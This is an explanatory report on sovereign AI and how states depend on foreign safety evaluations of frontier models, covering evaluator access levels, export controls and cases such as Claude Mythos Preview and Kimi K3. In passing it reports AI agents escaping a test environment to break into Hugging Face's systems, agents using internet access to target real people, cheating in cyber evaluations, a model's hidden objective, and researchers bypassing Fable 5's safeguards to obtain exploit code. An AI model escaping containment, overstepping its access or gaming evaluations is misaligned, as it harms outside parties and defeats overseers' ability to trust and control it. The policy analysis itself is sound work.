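# Relying on foreign AI safety evaluation when compute, model weights and data are in different countries

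## What sovereign AI controls and what safety evaluation adds

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the compute, models and data on which its use of artificial intelligence depends. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026. Governments worry that computing power is concentrated in a few countries. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in the United States and China.

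A government can own the hardware, host a model on it and keep all records in the country without knowing whether the model would help someone plan a cyber-attack. To find out, it needs a safety evaluation, which is a structured test of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from the model). Evaluators in the United States and the United Kingdom do most safety evaluations of frontier models, so governments elsewhere usually have to rely on foreign results.

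Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the countries that host frontier developers producer states. In practice, these are the United States and China. All other countries are, to varying degrees, dependent states. In June 2026, an American export directive led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, including in allied countries.

### Compute, weights and data

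Developers use compute to train a model, and whoever serves the finished model uses compute for inference, which means running it to get answers or actions. Training at the frontier costs two to three and a half times more each year, and Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no dependent state can keep up. They think these states can still gain control over inference, deployment and data.

Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its leading models. Its programme for governments lets a country run those models in local data centres and adapt them to local languages, but Meinhardt,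 Pava and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that the customer cannot inspect or modify the underlying system.

Data includes both the text a developer trains a model on and the records users later enter into it. Many governments care most about the records and ask for data residency, a requirement or promise that the data stay in the country, at least in storage and sometimes in processing too. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes this from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes the data. A localization rule keeps a copy in the country but may still let a foreign company open and manage it.

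### Location, ownership, operation and jurisdiction

If an American company stores records in Delhi, Indian law applies to them under the territorial principle because they are on Indian territory. The United States can also claim authority over what the company does abroad under the nationality principle, because the company is American. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever it is. The American law is the CLOUD Act of 2018.

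*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to examine who operates 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of total investment, and 56 percent of investment in projects described as being for AI. The estimate is rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, investment stands in for computing capacity, and the researchers found no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the investment. Excluding those projects, the American share of investment is three quarters.

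A claim of jurisdiction is also weaker than control. Several governments can claim authority over the same building, and Richardson and colleagues point out that a claim has practical effect only if the state can enforce it, the company cooperates and no existing treaty prevents it.

Cloud companies have built products around these distinctions. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is located in the European Union, separate from Amazon's global network, and only staff resident in the Union operate it. Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries. S3NS, a French cloud, runs on Google's technology, but the French group Thales holds the majority stake. Both keep data in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that Amazon's version gives narrower protection against American legal demands because its owner is American. They also note that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any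 order to suspend their European services, which suggests that the companies could receive such an order.

The location of model weights determines even less about who controls them, because weights can be copied. A developer that stores an encrypted copy in a foreign data centre still owns the model, often still operates it, and must still obey its own government's export rules.

### What the published definitions leave out

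Definitions of sovereign AI differ in what they expect a state to have. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes an ecosystem of layers: energy, chips and data centres, then models and data, then applications. It adds talent, capital, research, governance and security, which it says policy discussions tend to neglect. CSET calls it partial sovereignty when a country controls some layers and depends on foreign sources for others. Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford, define sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own deliberate choices about how it develops, deploys and governs AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) focuses on results, describing sovereign AI as letting a country influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with its national interests.

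These three definitions give different results for a country that rents American chips and runs a French model under a contract it can leave. On CSET's inventory, it depends on foreigners at two layers. It does rather well by the standard in Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), which emphasizes the capacity to choose and rearrange dependencies, because it can change supplier. Chatham House's definition also includes influence over AI that others build, and the country probably has very little. None of the three requires self-sufficiency. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, call control of every layer infeasible for almost any country.

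None of the three explicitly mentions the ability to evaluate a model either. It could fit under CSET's headings of governance and security, and Stanford's wording arguably implies it, since a government that cannot test a model has to rely on someone who can when making decisions about it.

Singh and Sengupta go as far as an equation, which makes the omission easier to see. They write a country's sovereignty as

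$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

where D stands for data, C for compute, M for control over models and N for norms. Each runs from 0 to 1 and grows with spending, quickly at first and then more slowly. The weights w, which add up to 1, express how much a government cares about each. Control over models gets an extra boost from the product of D and C, so a country with plenty of chips and no usable data gains nothing from that term. By norms they mean local languages, values and cultural priorities. A state could score close to 1 on this index without employing a single person able to test a model for dangerous behaviour. Elsewhere in the same paper the two authors argue that sovereignty wears away as a model receives updates, and that keeping it takes a lasting institutional capacity to audit models. That capacity has no term of its own in the equation.

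Two other works come closer to covering safety evaluation. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) includes autonomy over safety controls in its definition. That would cover the power to set a filter, but a state would still need a test to learn whether the filter works. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists several things one must know before believing a claim of sovereignty, including whether a ministry can evaluate a system's performance independently of the supplier. Performance is broader than safety, but the independence needed to evaluate it is the same.

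The neglect probably has a political cause. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that followed a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, describes the debate in middle powers and emerging economies as driven by concerns about dependence, extraction, market concentration and geopolitical subordination. Large cross-border risks, such as cyber-attacks or AI agents out of control, often seem remote by comparison. After the June withdrawal, most foreign governments worried much more about an American "kill switch" than about the capabilities that had alarmed Washington.

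### Evaluation and assurance

Evaluators answer a narrow question about a model under stated conditions. For example, two government bodies, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the evaluators first gave the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used piece of browser software, and measured how far it could turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on about twenty of the 41. The evaluators then had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. It reached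 step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Safety assurance is broader than evaluation. It includes all the evidence and checks behind a judgement that a system is safe enough. Here "system" means the model together with everything around it, such as filters, instructions, connected tools and the people who read its output. In the Kimi K3 test, for example, the evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do, so their results do not describe what a paying customer gets. To judge a particular system, a government would also need to know which safeguards are on, which tools and networks the model can reach, who watches its activity and who can stop it.

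Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a substantial share of near-term cyber risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can contain models on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. If they are right, a state with no evaluators can still provide a fair part of its own assurance, but not the part that depends on knowing what the model can do.

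That knowledge comes from few places. Developers test their own models first, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies. UK AISI is part of the British government, and US CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also issued the June 2026 export directive. Private evaluators such as METR in California and Apollo Research in London also test models. Britain is an odd case in Woodward and Rogoyski's scheme because it depends on foreign companies for frontier models, yet its institute produces test results that other dependent states would like to use. By Chatham House's account, Britain let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, which contributed to that dependence.

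### A ministry with two test reports

Suppose a ministry of social affairs in a dependent state uses an American company's closed model to read benefit applications, compare them with citizens' records and draft decisions for its clerks. The model runs in a data centre in the capital. Nobody in the government has tested it. The ministry's safety file contains only a report by UK AISI on tests it ran before the model's release and the developer's own report.

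| | Location | Owner | Operator | Law that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The capital | A domestic telecoms company | An American cloud company | Domestic, and American through the operator |
| Weights | An encrypted copy on the same servers | The American developer | The developer, which also sends updates | American export rules, and domestic law over the copy |
| Citizens' records | The same building | The ministry | The ministry, on the cloud company's software | Domestic, and American through the cloud company |

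The ministry controls a good deal:

- It chooses which records the model may read and which tasks it may do.
- It can require a clerk to approve every decision, and can keep its own log of what the model produced.
- It can hold the encryption keys to the stored records. This protects them less while the model is working, since the model needs readable text.
- It can take the telecoms company to a domestic court.
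- It can switch the service off.

What it must take on trust is mostly about the model:

- The weights on the servers are the ones that UK AISI tested, and no update since then has changed how the model behaves.
- The developer reported its bad results as well as its good ones.
- The safeguards work in the language of the applicants, on benefit records, with the cloud company's settings.
- The British evaluators looked for the dangers that matter to this ministry, and had enough time and access to find them.
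- The developer will go on supplying the model, and Washington will go on letting it.

Reliance means giving weight to another authority's assessment while still deciding for oneself. It would be reasonable if the ministry could check some of these points, but at present it can check hardly any. Its two reports are also less independent of each other than they appear, because UK AISI could test only what the developer agreed to give it.

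## What an evaluator must be given to test a frontier model

Evaluating a closed model starts with the developer's consent. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that the British government had memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all with commitments to work with the institute. It also had a research partnership with Google DeepMind. US CAISI reached a testing arrangement with Google and Microsoft in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

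After signing, the developer still decides which version of the model the evaluators see, what they may do with it and for how long. In UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the institute listed what it needs from a developer:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version the public will get
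- the ability to switch filters and other safeguards on and off
- permission to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on the evaluators' own examples
- regular talks with the company's own testers, including their internal results
- enough time before release
- a guarantee that the company will not log the test questions

Evaluators often have little time. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days, deeper tests with manual work one to two weeks, and a full round of expert testing several weeks. By that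 estimate, less than a week is enough only for automated tests. Access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). If it starts earlier, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one the evaluators tested.

### Levels of access

A language model passes text through many layers of calculation. Each layer produces numbers called activations, and the final step gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access by how much of this process an evaluator can see and change.

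| Level | What the evaluator can use | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning, and sometimes a version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that the evaluator's prompts happen to trigger | Behaviour that none of those prompts trigger |
| Grey-box | Also token probabilities, some activations, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | More precise success rates, and abilities that refusal training had covered up | Whatever only full internal access would reveal |
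| White-box | All activations, the filters themselves, gradients (how the output would shift if the internal numbers changed), and full control over fine-tuning | Abilities and behaviour that prompting missed entirely | How the company deploys the model, unless it also hands over documents |

Outside evaluators can often only query a model (black-box access). They cannot try every prompt, so if they find no dangerous ability, they may not have used the right prompts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

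Developers have reasons to refuse evaluators more access. An evaluator who sees token probabilities can work out parts of the model's design, and one who knows how to bypass the filters could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Evaluators would then see the model much better, but the developer could still end the session at any time.

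Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access helps compared with data (the number of queries an auditor may send) and compute. They trained small neural networks to do the auditor's job and gave them different mixes of the three. Data and compute helped more than access when the network had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals was decisive when the network had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's answer to a question for its answer to a different one. When the network had to spot lies in the output of four open-weight language models, reading a single internal layer made the crucial difference. On kinds of lies that were not in the network's training data, deeper access did not always help, but more compute did.

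None of these tasks measures a dangerous capability, and for the first two the researchers audited small models they had built themselves. The figures are therefore little evidence about frontier models. But the swapped-answer task resembles the position of a foreign government that queries a model on the developer's servers and has to trust that the answers come from the model on sale. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that a developer that refuses to show its model's internals could bargain by offering more queries or compute instead. In the swapped-answer task, these would have been a poor substitute for access to the internals.

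To interpret what they see, evaluators also need documents that describe the model's training data, the tools and filters the product will have, and the results of the developer's own tests. Sometimes they get very little of this. For example, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but such an assurance does not let an evaluator check anything.

Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed with OpenAI in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

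### From the choice of tests to the report for the developer

UK AISI chooses its tests by working out how someone could use a model to cause serious harm. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, for example, the test prompts should sound like one. This planning often requires secret information about methods of attack and the people who might use them, and governments have more of it than companies do. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that technology companies could not run national security evaluations on their own. An evaluator in a dependent state would need its country's intelligence agencies or an ally to share this information, and staff whom those agencies trust.

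The institute described four kinds of test in 2024:

- Automated question sets are cheap and cover many subjects. Another AI model usually grades the answers, and human experts check how well it grades.
- In agent tests, the model gets tools and works through a long task by itself.
- In red-teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help out of the model.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

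UK AISI writes its tests, scoring rules and much of its draft report before it gets access to a model, because there is little time afterwards. Once they have access, the evaluators adjust their prompts and tools to get the model's best performance. They practise on separate tasks from the ones they score, since otherwise they would overestimate the model's abilities. They also hide the tests from the developer as far as they can. Only named institute staff can see a given company's material, and each company and pre-release test has a code name.

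Evaluators test a model with safeguards on to learn what a user could get from the product and how hard the safeguards are to break, and with safeguards off to learn what the model can do at all. UK AISI says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it can disable developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner, and that the public cannot buy the models in that configuration. The institute also used to give agents open internet access in some cyber tests. In July 2026 several agents used that access to target real people and organisations, and UK AISI now requires a justification before granting it.

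The computing budget also affects the result. An agent that attacks a network reads and writes a great deal of text, and evaluators cap the number of tokens it may use. UK AISI sets the cap at 2.5 million tokens when it compares models on short cyber tasks and at 100 million in its simulated network attacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the price of one 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. Ten attempts with Opus would cost about $850, which almost any government could afford. Skilled staff are much harder to find. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and had to build the simulated networks itself.

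Analysts then compare the scores with those of human experts and earlier models. They also need to read the agents' transcripts, because a success rate can be misleading. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The developer gets the findings, ideally before release, and can use them to strengthen its safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the testing as helping companies decide whether and how to deploy a model. The institute does not certify models as safe because it thinks the science is too immature. The developer does not learn everything, however. In 2024 the institute did not want to reveal its full methods and was still working out how to tell a company about findings that touch on national security.

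### Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. UK AISI had tested it before deployment. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts.

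The other test used a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. This range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and Kimi K3 was later tested on it. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It took over the whole network in three attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

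The range has no defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network. However, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

UK AISI then received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six with about 26 to 88 percent, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. But the Cooling Tower results also suggest improvement, and the institute concluded that later versions of one model can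 differ meaningfully in capability. A foreign ministry that had read only the April results would have underestimated the newer version, which still had the same name.

Nobody could have repeated either test without Anthropic's consent, because doing so required access to the same checkpoint with the same permissions. Another evaluator would also have needed the range, which UK AISI built and described in a paper, or a good imitation. A dependent state could perhaps have paid for the tokens and built its own network, but it could not have obtained the model without Anthropic's agreement.

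### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment came out on 23 July, so the evaluators tested the model without the weights. US CAISI (2026) says they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, but does not say what about the hosting prevented the others.

The choice of tests affects how much the result can support. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single public benchmark, ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed around the 41 browser vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. The other models' scores come from more tasks in more areas, and Kimi K3's margin of error is wider. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had averaged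 16 steps with the same token limit. On this measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the closed models, which fits the four-to-seven-month gap UK AISI had found for other open-weight models.

Another evaluator could repeat part of this assessment. ExploitBench is public, and in July an evaluator could have used Moonshot's service, although Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so any institute with enough hardware can now run its own copy. Woodward and Rogoyski put the model at 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which at one byte each would fill 2.8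 terabytes of memory, far more than a single chip can hold.

An institute that holds the weights has the deepest access without having to ask for it. It can read the activations, fine-tune the model and take as long as it likes. A developer such as Moonshot cannot log the institute's questions, change its copy or withdraw it. Testing the safeguards of such a model is less useful, because anyone else with the weights can remove them. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes US CAISI, makes this point in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

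Even so, other countries could repeat only half of the comparison, because they cannot switch off the safeguards on the closed American models as the evaluators did. An institute in Delhi or Ottawa could measure Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, but its scores for the American models would probably be too low because the safeguards would block some of the work. The range, The Last Ones, is another obstacle because it must be private. US CAISI says that the assessment used public and private benchmarks, and ExploitBench is public.

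UK AISI announced in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were out. By 25 November it had listed no such evaluation on its blog.

### What other governments receive

When UK AISI began testing, the trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The institute would publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. UK AISI calls its public report on trends in frontier AI "just a snapshot" of its work.

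UK AISI's two posts on Mythos Preview give the number of attempts, the token limit, the average number of steps and the main weaknesses of the test. They leave out the agents' transcripts, the exact prompts, the terms of UK AISI's access and anything Anthropic told it about internal tests. Both posts are about cyber-attacks. UK AISI also works on chemical and biological misuse, but the posts do not show whether it tested Mythos Preview for that, or what it found.

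If a public report leaves out the transcripts, another government cannot see whether a failed run ended because the model lacked the skill, ran out of tokens or refused. It also needs the prompts to judge how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full transcript of a successful attack could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on published tests. A government with its own evaluators could still use the report to decide what to test first, but one without them mostly has to accept the conclusions as they are.

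Published reports on open-weight models can be more detailed. For GLM-5.2, US CAISI published a full assessment with appendices on its methods, and another institute can check the findings on its own copy of the model.

Some governments get more information about evaluations than the public reports contain, but a country without a sharing agreement has only those reports. UK AISI says it shares findings with allies, and it promised information-sharing channels with international partners in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Its 2024 agreement with the American institute covered joint tests and shared access to models. In May 2026, UK AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to share research findings, and a month later Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. An agreement to share research does not necessarily include unpublished results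 on a named model, which may contain information that belongs to the developer.

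## How access for foreign evaluators has been granted and withdrawn

A foreign evaluator can test an American model only if the developer consents and the American government does not forbid it. UK AISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, so it cannot enforce them if a company changes its mind, and a company that wants to continue must still obey an American order to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producer state can withdraw within days, even from an ally.

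When a state loses the use of a model, its ministries, companies and cyber defenders have to work without it. Losing only the ability to test the model doesn't interrupt their work, but the government no longer has its own evidence of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In 2026 American allies faced both losses, sometimes at different times.

### Project Glasswing and the European Commission

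In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and did not sell the model to the public. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the inner circle included 12 American technology companies, among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also had access. UK AISI received the model separately, to evaluate it.

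European governments had much less access. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. Those talks gave the German agency some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, was in regular contact with Anthropic, but the Commission did not answer when Politico asked whether the office had access to Mythos.

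Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost that access within days because of the American directive. The Decoder does not report that Anthropic refused a request from the Commission, so the record supports a long delay by the company followed by a block by the US government.

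The Decoder attributes Europe's weak position to a lack of technical staff. UK AISI has £100 million in public funding and can pay above standard government rates, while the AI Office was still having trouble filling leadership posts in autumn 2025. This explanation is plausible for April, when Anthropic decided whom to invite, but not for September, when UK AISI had the same staff and still could not test a new Anthropic model.

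European law was also of limited help. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic would have had binding duties if it had put the model on the European market. The Commission's guidelines can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Commission said it was studying the question. If Caroli is right, much of the law on dangerous models does not apply to a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous.

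### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week later, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

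On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

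The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign person in the world, which was unprecedented.

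Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the way the department used these powers new in several respects:

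- The department treated the AI model itself as a controlled item. An earlier rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered only model weights.
- It treated remote use of the model as an export. Its own published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.
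- It used a ground tied to particular countries to require a licence for the whole world.

Remote use matters most to foreign evaluators, because they usually test closed models on the developer's servers. If a query from London counts as an export, the Commerce Department can stop a British evaluation by requiring a licence. It is doubtful that the department has this power, since Congress was considering a bill to grant authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond the law. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, so the court may never have to decide.

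### The American reasons and the partial lifting

The government did not publish the June letter, so its reasons are known only through the legal grounds, later statements and press reports. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse advanced models. Limiting the spread of cyber capability is therefore the best-documented motive.

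The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the method had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work.

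Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that US CAISI tested the safeguards before and after a repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, a weakness in Fable 5 alone can hardly explain a worldwide ban. Mythos 5 raised a different problem because it had fewer safeguards and the danger depended on who had access to it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

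The government lifted the restrictions in stages:

- On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not mention Fable 5.
- On 30 June, a further letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its wording, which covers exports, re-exports and the release of the models to foreign nationals inside the United States.
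- On 1 July, Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

This sequence put American defenders ahead of foreign ones. Anthropic described the first institutions to regain access to Mythos 5 as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Securing American systems first would be a plausible reason for that order, but no official quoted in these reports gave it.

Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was "coordinating" with the government on wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad. The company was therefore still seeking the government's agreement, although under the letter's wording it no longer needed a licence. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

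American evaluators had better access after the episode than before. According to Chatham House, an executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for testing, with a period of 30 days before general release. Anthropic now promised the American government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing capacity for their tests. It made no similar promise to foreign institutes in that announcement. The repair also made part of the British evidence out of date, because UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and by July the model had a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests). Anthropic named US CAISI as a tester of the new version and did not mention UK AISI.

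OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this.

### Reactions in London and Seoul

British politicians soon questioned the value of voluntary access. In the Lords debate of 16 June, one peer claimed that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of both models before launch, including one that could yield instructions for dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released them regardless. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. The peer wanted a law that would let the institute delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model in the United Kingdom. Such a law could not force an American company to hand over a model that American law forbids it to export.

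Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, proposed that Britain train its own model for millions of pounds rather than billions. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out a different approach on 8 July in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said the United States had delayed British access to advanced models in recent weeks, and asked how to reduce the risk of relying on it. Narayan's answer was mostly about chips and data centres. He wanted Britain to secure enough foreign chips, buy from more suppliers and build up a few specialities that other countries need. More chips in Britain would help to run models there, but they would not give British evaluators any right to test a closed American model.

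The national safety institutes raised the matter when they met in Seoul in July. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates wanted earlier access to relevant American government information before Washington took similar action again. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, also said that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. The delegates asked for a warning and the reasons behind a decision, which would help an institute advise its own government but would not give it a say in the decision.

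Chatham House objected to the policy on security grounds, arguing that restrictions on allies and their safety institutes would weaken the evidence and cooperation governments need in a shared crisis, and would not prepare the United States for one. It also doubted that controls could fully stop the technology from spreading. During the June crisis, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7. Chatham House expected the scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access. For the United States, the case for restricting access is stronger for cyber-defence partners using Mythos 5 than for evaluators. A partner may hold a powerful model on many machines for months, while an evaluator such as UK AISI has secure arrangements and few staff. As Mayer Brown and Anthropic describe it, the June letter did not distinguish between partners and evaluators.

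### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September. UK AISI had not been able to test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that similar American bodies had tested it, and that Anthropic had never before left UK AISI out of pre-release testing.

Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation for refusing access, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. British officials told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. But de Zoete also wrote that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This gives some reason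 to doubt the officials' view, since any such shift had not reached all American companies at that point.

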